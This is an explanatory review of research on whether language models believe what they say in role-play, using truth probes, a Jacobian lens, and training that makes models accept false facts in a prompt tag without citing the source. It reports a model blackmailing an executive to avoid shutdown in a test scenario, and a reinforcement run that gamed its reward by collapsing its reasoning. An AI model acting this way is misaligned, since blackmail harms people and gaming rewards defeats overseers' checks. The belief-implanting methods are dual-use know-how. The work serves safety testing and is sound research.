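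For contrast, the researchers also tested models with emergent misalignment, which means that training on a narrow set of bad examples made them behave badly on many other subjects. Here the bad examples were harmful medical advice. These models had no historical character to play, so the researchers tested them with false statements on 13 topics, from Holocaust denial to geography.

| Training | Llama 3.3 70B defends its false claims | Llama 3.3 70B reasons from them | Qwen3-8B defends its false claims |
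|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | 14.2% | 34.5% | 17.3% |
| Character training | 62.3% | 70.1% | 41.6% |
| Emergent misalignment | 56% | 82% | 43% |

Characters that existed only in the context had the lowest defence rate. The published chart orders the four methods from shallow to deep, and the rate rises at each step, so the system prompt falls below the 14.2% for persona fine-tuning.

A post summarising *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* gives a typical example of a model dropping a claim while staying in character. When challenged about the aether, the model fine-tuned to speak as Darwin replied, "I confess I am no physicist", and added that it should never have spoken with such certainty.

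Sturgeon and colleagues interpret this as weak commitment to the character's beliefs. It could also be good acting, because the prompt describes Darwin as modest and ready to admit uncertainty, and a naturalist of 1882 might well have deferred to physicists. But modesty alone would have made the characters back down as often when they were right as when they were wrong. For beliefs that are still true today, they held their position 64.9% of the time. The model's modern knowledge therefore seems to affect when Darwin gives way, even though he never mentions it.

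In only 0.5% of cases, the persona-fine-tuned models defended falsehoods that the character would have rejected, compared with 13.5% after character training. Some of the gain from character training therefore came from a general reluctance to back down, though most was specific to the character's beliefs.

The study's main text presents the 56% for emergent misalignment as a rate for falsehoods about historical atrocities, but the 390 statements behind it cover all 13 topics. The misaligned models also defended false claims at high rates on neutral subjects, where the false statements include "Paris is the capital of Germany". In one printed reply, the model answered the challenge with "I can see how it might seem that way, but" and then repeated its sentence about Pol Pot word for word. A habit of repetition alone would have protected true statements equally, but Llama defended those only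 35% of the time.

### Raw scores and calibrated scores

The researchers also applied a truth probe, trained on plain true and false statements, to the model's activations. They put each statement in a user's message and took the reading at its last token.

Almost every kind of statement scored lower once the model was in character, including obvious truths. Scores for the character's own false beliefs fell least. With the system prompt, they dropped by 0.91 on average at layer 30, compared with 1.88 for the matched falsehoods. Sturgeon and colleagues call this difference (0.97) the protection gap. At layer 56, which they used for their main results, the gap was 0.86 for the system prompt, 0.93 for persona fine-tuning, 0.56 for character training and 0.46 for 32 examples in context. Under the system prompt, it was positive for all 15 characters.

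These gaps are in the probe's raw units, which have no natural maximum, so they show the direction of the effect better than its size. To judge size, the researchers used a calibrated scale on which 0 is the model's average score for false statements and 1 its average for true ones. Persona fine-tuning raised the score of the character's false beliefs by only 0.05, to 0.43, while statements that were true both then and now scored 0.86. Emergent misalignment raised the score of falsehoods about atrocities by 0.28. For the system prompt, the clearest calibrated figure comes from Qwen3-8B, where the protection gap was 0.033 and positive for only 9 of the 15 characters.

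The calibrated results for character training depend heavily on the probe. Fine-tuning can change the direction in the activations that separates true from false, so the researchers retrained the probe on each fine-tuned model. With the retrained probe, the protection gap on Llama was 0.20 for character training and about −0.03 for persona fine-tuning, so the selective effect of persona fine-tuning disappeared. The gap for character training was 0.04 with the original probe, and 0.39 when they kept the original direction but reset the two ends of the scale for the new model. It was positive in all three cases, but its size varied about tenfold.

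The models' behaviour is independent evidence of a real change after character training. The character-trained models denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the unmodified model, and the increase appeared for all 15 characters.

Another problem is that several of the supporting analyses use layer 30 of Llama, including the breakdown by kind of statement and a test of whether the probe's score for a belief predicts whether the model defends it. In that test, the defence rate rose from about 7% for low-scoring beliefs to 27% for high-scoring ones. But the researchers trained the original probe on bare text, and when they tested it on statements in chat format, it did no better than chance at layers 24 to 30. At layer 56, it ranked a true statement above a false one 92% of the time. The link between score and defence may be real, but it would be more convincing at layer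 56.

### Why a prompted cake looks true and a prompted aether doesn't

The cake study seems to contradict these results, because a convincing system prompt could reverse a standard probe's readings of true and false claims. Both studies used Llama 3.3 70B, so the difference can't be due to the model, but the experiments differed in at least four ways.

The cake prompt argued for a particular claim about the world, while the Darwin prompt described a person and left the model to work out what he would think about light. The Darwin prompt offered no evidence for the aether, and a model has to keep track of which facts Darwin didn't know to imitate him well. The cake prompt also contained the false answer, and Niu and colleagues had shown that a word becomes more likely in the reply merely by appearing in the context.

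The claims differed in plausibility too. The aether contradicts basic physics, as the cubic law of gravity does. In the cake study, prompting also had less effect on the probe when a claim was this egregiously false.

The two studies probed statements from different speakers. Slocum and colleagues appended each possible answer to a multiple-choice question, so they were probing a statement that the model itself was making. In the Darwin study, the user made the statement, and a model can play Darwin without attributing Darwin's opinions to the user. Sturgeon and colleagues write that their results barely change when the model makes the statements instead, but the appendix they cite for this reports a different check, on whether fine-tuning rotates the probe.

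Finally, the cake study counted reversals, while the Darwin study measured distances. In an invented example, the false answer moves from 0.45 to 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the true answer moves from 0.55 to 0.45. The cake study would count this as a complete reversal because both answers crossed the midpoint, while the Darwin study would report a rise of 0.10 for the false answer. This difference can explain part of the disagreement if many of the cake study's claims started near the midpoint, as plausible claims might.

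### Readings that flip during a conversation

*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that role-play can reverse a probe's reading of what a model represents as true. The researchers worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, and used yes-or-no questions with balanced answers. They applied the probe at the word "Yes" or "No" in the model's own reply.

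Their summary measure is a margin. For each question, it subtracts the probe's score for the false answer from its score for the true answer, and it adds up the results:

margin = Σ [ φ(q, true answer) − φ(q, false answer) ]

Here φ(q, a) is the probe's score for answer a to question q. If the true answer scores 2.0 and the false one −1.5, the question contributes 3.5. If the scores later become −0.5 and 1.0, it contributes −1.5, and the probe now rates the false answer as the more factual. (These scores are invented as well.)

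In a warm-up test, a user announced "opposite day" and the conversation included a few reversed answers, after which the probe's readings for unrelated science questions flipped. Lampinen and colleagues suspected that their probe had learned to detect the answer the model was supposed to give. Jayabahu demonstrated the same ambiguity with the game of allies and rivals. Lampinen and colleagues therefore retrained the probe on questions asked both normally and on opposite day, which forced it to find a pattern that stayed the same in both.

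They then replayed scripted conversations as though Gemma had written the model's side. In one, the model praised the spiritual power of chakras and ended by describing itself as a god. Even with the more careful probe, the readings for questions about chakras reversed, while those for general science questions stayed roughly the same. Gemma's answers changed in the same way.

| Questions | Accuracy with no earlier conversation | Accuracy after the chakra conversation |
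|---|---|---|
| General science | 99.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity, such as whether it is a language model | 90.0% | 63.3% |
| Chakras | 77.8% | 0% |

Another script had two copies of a language model argue over whether they were conscious. After a few turns, the probe's readings swung back and forth with the side the model was speaking for. Exposure to a claim can't easily explain the swings, since both sides' claims were already in the context, so they seem to depend on which side the model is voicing. Stories had much less effect. The readings hardly moved after Gemma had supposedly written a science fiction story about a civilisation inside the Sun.

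The effect was strongest in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma, somewhat weaker in the 12-billion version and slight in the 4-billion one. If that trend continued, Llama 3.3 70B should be at least as changeable, and its size wouldn't explain why Darwin's beliefs barely changed. The position of the probe and the content of the context are more likely explanations.

| What the context contains | Probe reads the user's statement | Probe reads the model's answer |
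|---|---|---|
| Arguments for a false claim | Not tested | Claim looks true (Slocum and colleagues) |
| A character's description, without the tested claims | Small shift (Sturgeon and colleagues) | Reportedly much the same, but without published figures in the cited appendix (Sturgeon and colleagues) |
| A conversation in which the model has made the claims | Not tested | Readings reverse (Lampinen and colleagues) |

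Only Sturgeon and colleagues report trying both probe positions, and the table would benefit most from the scores for the aether as the model's own statement. If those scores did stay almost the same, the content of the context matters more than the position of the probe. If they reversed instead, the probe would be tracking what the current speaker is willing to assert, and the cake results would be weak evidence of belief.

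This matters for using probes as lie detectors, because telling a lie from a mistake requires knowing what the model believes. A probe fitted to short, ordinary questions would have classified the chakra claims as factual. Lampinen and colleagues also found that pushing the activations along a fixed direction could have opposite effects on the answer at different points in a conversation. Sturgeon and colleagues describe the persona models as somewhere between honest and deceptive, since their truth readings shift only partway with the role.

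### Plausibility in place of belief

True sentences tend to be more common in text than false ones and to fit better with other true sentences, so a probe trained to detect truth could score well by detecting how likely or coherent a statement is. This is a particular concern for the Darwin study, because the beliefs of past centuries are mostly plausible but false.

The truth probe wasn't simply detecting which statements sound Victorian. If it had been, the characters' beliefs, such as the aether, would have scored higher than the matched falsehoods from the start, but the two kinds had nearly the same average before the model took on a character. The researchers also trained a separate probe to tell the two kinds apart. It was right 95.2% of the time, but its direction was almost unrelated to the truth probe's (a cosine similarity of −0.003, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means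 unrelated ones).

But context can change how plausible a statement is. After several paragraphs about Darwin's life, "The aether carries light" is a likelier sentence than before, and a probe that tracks likelihood would register the difference even if what the model represents as true about physics hadn't changed. The control experiments on Llama fit this explanation. Replacing a character's 32 examples with general facts, such as facts about Antarctica, still produced a protection gap of 0.33 at layer 30. Examples from the other characters' lives produced a gap of 0.67, about three quarters of the 0.88 produced by the character's own examples. On Qwen3-8B, only the character's own examples produced a gap, so the explanation may not hold for every model.

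The researchers tried to rule out plausibility as an explanation for the link between the probe and the model's defence of a belief. They replaced each statement's score with how much training had changed it, and the link weakened only a little. This controls for how plausible the statements were before training, but not for changes in plausibility that come with the character. A more direct check would compare the probe's readings with the probability the model gives each sentence, in and out of character.

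### Four accounts of who is speaking

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) proposed describing what a chatbot says as role-play, so that people can use everyday words such as "deceive" about the character without crediting the model with human traits it lacks. Both research teams use this idea to explain opposite findings. Sturgeon and colleagues call Darwin's speech shallow role-play because the truth readings hardly moved. Lampinen and colleagues, with Shanahan among them, attribute their reversals to role-play because the readings moved so easily and moved back. Because role-play fits both results, it doesn't predict how far a probe's reading will shift, but it does predict that any shift should follow the role and end with it. The argument about consciousness is good evidence for that prediction.

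According to Sturgeon and colleagues, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) hold that a model constantly selects the persona that best fits the context, because pretraining taught it to take on the persona of whoever wrote the text it was continuing. On this view, a prompt or 300 examples can select a Darwin persona already in the model without changing what the model knows about light. Sturgeon and colleagues suggest the same explanation for persona fine-tuning. They hypothesize that emergent misalignment also changes the model's worldview, which the probe results suggest but do not establish.

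*To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* reports a result that fits persona selection well. After training on documents that said "Qwen3 believes X, even though X is false", the model acted as if it believed X only when the system prompt called it Qwen3, so the belief it had learned was tied to that name. The effect was smaller for harmful beliefs.

Berczi, who helped develop the method of inducing a persona from examples, argues that role-play and persona selection are compatible. Berczi calls the method "largely role-play" in a forum comment, because the models infer that the user wants a particular persona and try to identify it. Fine-tuning may differ mainly in whether the model is "aware" of playing a character.

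The philosopher David Chalmers (2025) distinguishes a model that plays a role from one that has realised it, and the Darwin study was meant to measure that distinction. A model that has realised Darwin should defend the aether, reason from it and deny that continents drift. Persona fine-tuning mostly fails the first two requirements, and the probe's scores did not drop for truths that the characters would have rejected. Character training meets all three to some degree in Llama, although the scores drop only with the retrained probe.

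Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, set out in 1971, is a less demanding standard. It is reasonable to attribute a belief to a system when doing so helps predict its behaviour, whatever is happening inside. Sturgeon and colleagues use the word "belief" in this spirit. Attributing a belief in the aether to the fine-tuned Darwin correctly predicts his opening statement, but usually not his reply after the user mentions that experts disagree. For the character-trained model, the same attribution predicts that reply about six times in ten.

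## Training a model to believe whatever its prompt states

The prompt that made a model speak as Darwin also told it never to break character, which ruled out any mention of the prompt. Without that instruction, models usually reveal where a false fact came from. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Ananya Sutradhar and Fabien Roger put false facts in the system prompt of Qwen3-8B, a small open model. When the model went along with a fact, it almost always cited the prompt in its reply or its reasoning, with phrases such as "the provided facts state that". They took this as a sign that the model was following the fact like an instruction, and tried to train a model to treat any fact in its prompt as its own knowledge.

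For safety tests, Sutradhar and Roger wanted a single training run that would teach a model to believe whatever its prompt states. Testers may need to know how a model behaves when it wrongly believes it is in real use. Synthetic document fine-tuning, Slocum and colleagues' most successful method, can implant a belief, but every new set of facts needs its own training run.

### A fact in a tag, then a document

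They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 10,280 false facts in 31 fields, from astronomy to video games, in the same four classes as the cake study. One egregious false fact is that light travels slower than sound in air. One dated after the cutoff is that CERN announced a new "chrono force" in March 2026. Each false fact has a true counterpart.

As in the cake study, models wrote a universe context for each fact and then up to 500 documents that assumed the fact was true. A final editing pass removed hedges and any hint of the true version. The main model was trained on documents about 1,025 of the facts.

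Unlike in the cake study, each document follows a system prompt that contains its fact inside a tag labelled "facts". In one training example, the tag states that the Juno probe found in December 2026 that Jupiter's Great Red Spot had vanished, and a wistful essay about the lost storm follows. The researchers masked the tag, meaning that they scored the model's predictions only on the essay. The model therefore learned what kind of text to write after reading a tag, but not to produce tags itself.

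A model trained on these documents might still come to believe that the storm has vanished even when the tag is absent, or it might treat the tag as a sign that the text after it is false. The researchers added other examples to prevent both errors.

| Type of example | Tag | Text the model learns to write | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document | False fact | An article that assumes the fact | Teaches the model to go along with the tag |
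| Document | True fact | An article that assumes the fact | Stops the tag from signalling a falsehood |
| Chat | None, or empty | The original model's own answer | Keeps the model unchanged when there is no fact |
| Chat | A fact unrelated to the question | The original model's own answer | Teaches the model to leave irrelevant facts out |

Chats made up only 5.6% of the 526,740 examples, but they seem to have mattered a great deal. When the researchers trained on documents alone, the false beliefs leaked into untagged conversations at a rate of 0.56, compared with 0.10 for models trained in the ordinary way on a single fact. The model also came to believe the facts without the tag at the two higher learning rates they tried, so they chose the lowest.

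### The belief rate

The researchers tested the model on 25 facts that it had never trained on, after checking that none was too similar to a training fact. For comparison, they fine-tuned 25 separate models in the ordinary way, each on 10,000 documents about one fact.

Their main measure, the belief rate, is the share of responses that act on the fact without naming the tag or the prompt as its source. The judge, another language model, reads the reasoning as well as the reply. A response that uses the false fact throughout but mentions "the provided facts" once in its reasoning counts as a failure. They use "belief" to mean only that the model behaves as if it believes the fact.

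The belief rate is stricter than the generality scores in the cake study, because that study's judge had no instructions about replies that credit the prompt. But attribution is an imperfect sign of role-play. Someone who learns a shop's closing time from a notice on the door may say "according to the notice, it closes at six" and believe it. A lack of attribution is even weaker evidence of belief, since an actor playing Darwin doesn't cite the script.

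Three of the tests, like those of Slocum and colleagues, require the model to use the fact. One fact is that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas. The model had to plan a trip to Canada's capital with the altitude in mind, name the highest national capital in North America, and estimate the elevation of Canada's capital in metres.

On the questions about consequences and the numerical estimates, the new model treated the facts in its prompt as its own knowledge nearly as often as the models trained on a single fact did. This held for egregious facts, subtle ones and events before the cutoff. The model often invented support for the facts, and in one response it dismissed the true account as outdated. On practical tasks, such as debugging code, it attributed the facts to its prompt far more often than the single-fact models did.

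Events after the cutoff did worse than single-fact training on every test, even though the weights hold nothing that contradicts them and ordinary fine-tuning implants them easily. The researchers' explanation is that the model attributes such events to the context because it has no prior knowledge of them. If so, the attribution is correct, since the prompt is the model's only source, but the belief rate counts it as a lack of belief.

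### How much the number of facts matters

The researchers trained further versions on 100 to 10,000 facts, with 100 documents per fact. On simple questions about unseen facts, belief rose from 0.09 for the original model to 0.65 after 100 training facts and 0.86 after 10,000. Beyond 100 facts, each tenfold increase added about 0.1.

Some of those replies probably credit the prompt. An appendix gives the rate for replies that never credit it as about 0.54 after 100 facts and 0.76 after 4,000. The original model's 0.09, however, seems to count only replies that don't credit the prompt. In a separate test, the same model went along with the false fact in 30% of responses, but in only 8% without citing the prompt. The rise is large by either measure, but the published figures may exaggerate it a little.

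More documents about the same facts helped much less. With only 40 facts, the rate without attribution was 0.21 after one document per fact, 0.28 after 100 and 0.32 after 500. The model seems to need many unrelated facts to learn the general rule that the tag's contents are always true.

All of these test facts came from the same generator as the training facts, so the model could have learned to accept only one style of falsehood. To check this, the researchers tested the model on 25 claims from each of two public datasets, including the claim "The occupation of Akshay Kumar is haiku poet" (he is an Indian film star). Belief without attribution on these claims was only about 0.16 after 100 training facts but reached about 0.6 after 4,000. The method carries over to facts from other sources, but belief in them is lower.

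The rate without attribution also depended on the form of the fact, falling from 0.77 to about 0.4 when the tag held a news article or a policy document instead of a single sentence. Retrieval software usually supplies documents, and this model still tended to mention them in its answers.

The results for the largest model tested, Qwen3.6-27B, are the best reason to doubt that the method will scale. Most of the work used models with 7 or 8 billion weights. After training on 1,000 or 4,000 facts, Qwen3.6-27B went along with about 90% of false facts, but the rate without attribution never rose above 20%. It had mostly learned to follow the tag and say so. Sutradhar and Roger expect stronger models to be harder to convince, because they know more and are better at noticing a conflict. They suggest that training on more facts may make up for this, but they haven't shown that it does.

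### Under challenge

Two tests challenged the false facts. In the first, the question assumed the true version. For example, a user might remark that New York City sits on the Atlantic coast and ask which ferry has the best view of the skyline. The model had to contradict the user to keep to the false fact. The models trained on a single fact did better than the new model in every class.

In the second test, the user asked about the fact and objected twice, the second time claiming to have checked authoritative references. A conversation counted as a success only if the model asserted the false fact at both the start and the end. Across 80 facts, the original model succeeded in 0.6% of conversations and the new one in 47%. This is much better than plain prompting but worse than single-fact training. Results were again weakest for egregious facts and events after the cutoff.

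When the trained models did keep to their tagged facts, they could be very hard to correct. One model had a tagged fact that Bill Gates founded Apple in Seattle in 1995. Told that, according to Apple's own history page, the company started in Cupertino in 1976, the model kept to the tagged fact and attributed the confusion to a 2006 rebranding that it had made up. This counts as robust belief, but a model would also be expected to respond this way if it had learned from thousands of documents to explain away anything that disagrees with the tag, whether or not the tag is right. Repeating the test with true facts in the tag and false objections from the user would help to distinguish the two explanations.

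### Rewarding a model for not naming its source

After the document training, the model still sometimes attributed facts to the prompt, so the researchers added reinforcement learning, which makes replies that earn a reward more likely. They put a false fact from the training set in the tag, asked a question about it and had the model write eight responses. A judge gave each response a reward of 1 if it treated the fact as true and never mentioned the tag or the system prompt, even in its reasoning, and 0 otherwise. The researchers also mixed in ordinary questions and rewarded the model for answering as the original model would.

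Attribution fell on the unseen facts, and the model matched the single-fact models on some tests. It also kept to its facts more often when the user objected, doing so in 55% of conversations. It did slightly worse than before on questions that assumed the true account.

The trouble is that the reward is almost exactly the belief rate. A model can earn it by coming to treat the fact as its own knowledge or by learning to leave out the source. Suppose that in 100 responses a model uses the false fact 20 times without mentioning the prompt, uses it 50 times while citing the prompt, and rejects it 30 times. Its belief rate is 20%. If training teaches it only to drop the phrase "the provided facts", the rate rises to 70%, and the model goes along with the fact exactly as often as before. (These numbers are invented.)

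This problem occurred in the researchers' failed attempts. In one run, the policy collapsed to almost empty reasoning on every question and scored a belief rate of 1.0, since a model that writes no reasoning can't reveal there that its answer came from the prompt. They had tried to prevent this by requiring at least 200 characters of reasoning, but 95% of the shortest responses that passed still reached the answer with little real reasoning. They also judged that 17% of the responses that earned the reward didn't show genuine belief. Under an earlier reward that gave partial credit for indirect references to the prompt, the belief rate reached 0.95, but 78% to 93% of the believing responses to direct questions cited the prompt.

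Sutradhar and Roger acknowledge that training against one of their measures makes the results harder to trust. They respond that they rewarded the model on one kind of question and tested it on others. This makes it less likely that the model memorised how to pass the tests, but a habit of leaving out the source could carry over to new questions as easily as a belief could. After this stage, the model's not mentioning the source is no longer good evidence of either the habit or the belief. Better evidence has to come from something the training didn't reward.

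### Looking for doubt in the middle layers

For that they used the Jacobian lens, which Anthropic researchers introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Fouilhé and colleagues had converted activations into word scores as if each layer were the last. The new lens first corrects for what the remaining layers usually do. For each layer ℓ, it uses a matrix

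J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Here h_ℓ,t is the activation vector at layer ℓ and token t, and h_final,t′ is the last-layer vector at that token or a later one. The derivative measures how much a small change in h_ℓ,t would change h_final,t′. Averaging over many texts and positions removes effects specific to any one of them. Multiplying an activation by J_ℓ and converting the result into word scores gives a ranked list of words that the activation generally makes the model more likely to output, now or later.

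The lens can detect content that never appears in a reply. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 played one of 40 characters, the words "disclaimer" and "fictional" often ranked high at the start of its turn, though not when it spoke as Claude. The Anthropic researchers interpret this as the model keeping track that it is playing a part. A similar trace in a model that follows a false prompt would be a sign that it was following the prompt without believing it.

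At each position, Sutradhar and Roger counted how many of the lens's top ten words were about falsity, then averaged the counts over the middle layers. Their list of such words has 15 in English, such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken", and 35 in Chinese, because Qwen's activations often point to Chinese words. The table gives the average at the end of the tag, just after the model has read the fact.

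| Model | Fact in the tag | Falsity words in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Trained on a single fact | Its own false fact | 0.006 |
| Trained on a single fact | False facts from the other models | 0.324 |
| Trained on many tagged facts | False, never seen in training | 0.013 |
| Trained on many tagged facts | True | 0.010 |

The original model represented the false facts as false, while the newly trained model represented them almost exactly as it did true ones. The pattern was similar while the models wrote their answers, and in the model trained with reinforcement learning. It also held when the researchers refitted the lens to each trained model, in case fine-tuning had changed the activations too much for the original lens to read.

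This is the best evidence that the training did more than teach the model to stay silent, since no reward depended on the lens. It shows that the model stopped registering the facts as false, but not that it took them to be true. A model that had learned not to check anything inside the tag would give the same reading. In another test, which fits that possibility, the researchers put plainly false statements in the system prompt without the tag, and the count was 1.74 for the original model but only 0.31 to 0.34 for the trained ones. Training had therefore weakened the reaction to false statements in the system prompt generally, and had almost removed it inside the tag.

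The lens readings also don't explain which facts the model gave up before the reinforcement stage. At that point, it abandoned or never asserted the false fact in more than half of the conversations with objections, and the reading for a fact had almost no relation to whether the model held on to it (rank correlation 0.03). The readings were more informative after that stage, when the model held on less often to facts whose readings contained more falsity words (−0.37).

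The word list is also limited to signs of error. The Anthropic team's role-playing model showed "disclaimer" and "fictional", and neither is among the list's English words or the senses given for its Chinese ones. A model that was playing along might not register "wrong" at all. Using words for fiction and pretence would be a more direct test of whether the model is playing a role.

The lens can miss things. It identifies only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its developers studied it mainly in large production models. They don't know whether small models have equally rich content for it to read. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, by an outside researcher whom Anthropic invited to comment, reports reproducing the core claims on Qwen3.6-27B. The reviewer finds the lens useful for suggesting hypotheses but expects it to overlook some concepts and raise many false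 alarms. The overlooked concepts are the greater concern when the lens finds almost nothing.

### Side effects and a blackmail test

The new method did less damage than single-fact training to the models' ability to tell real things from invented ones. The researchers asked the models whether various things were real or fictional, including their own inventions, such as a mineral called orrenite and the Ondari River. The original model gave the invented things a 0.8% chance of being real, compared with an average of 34% for the single-fact models and 12% for the new model. Confidence in real things barely changed. Training on many confident documents about one invented fact seems to make a model more likely to believe other inventions, and tying the facts to a tag limits this.

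The researchers then tried the method on the kind of safety test it was meant for. In a scenario from earlier Anthropic research, the model is an email assistant at a fictional company and learns from the inbox that an executive is having an affair and will shut the model down at 5 p.m. The test is whether the model uses the affair to pressure him. The 8-billion-weight model almost never did, so the results come from Qwen3.6-27B.

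Telling the trained model that the mailbox was a real corporate account made no clear difference to how often it resorted to blackmail, wherever the statement appeared. It did so in 8 of 120 runs with the statement in the tag, 13 with it in the ordinary system prompt, 20 with it in the user's message, and 13 without it. The model also had little suspicion for the statement to remove, since it said that the scenario was a test in only 5 of 120 runs. Giving the model a goal of putting results before ethics raised blackmail from 11 to 23 of 60 runs when the goal was in the ordinary system prompt, but only to 14 when it was in the tag.

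Sutradhar and Roger do not claim that the model believed these statements about its own situation, because they measured only whether its behaviour changed. Those are the beliefs a safety tester would most want to control, and they differ in kind from the facts the model trained on, such as the loss of Jupiter's Great Red Spot. It is also unclear whether the trained model is a good stand-in for the original. Qwen3.6-27B resorted to blackmail in 121 of 240 runs before any of this training and in 33 of 240 afterwards. That drop is larger than the effect of any fact or goal the researchers put in the prompt, and they would need to explain it before using the trained model to predict what the original would do.
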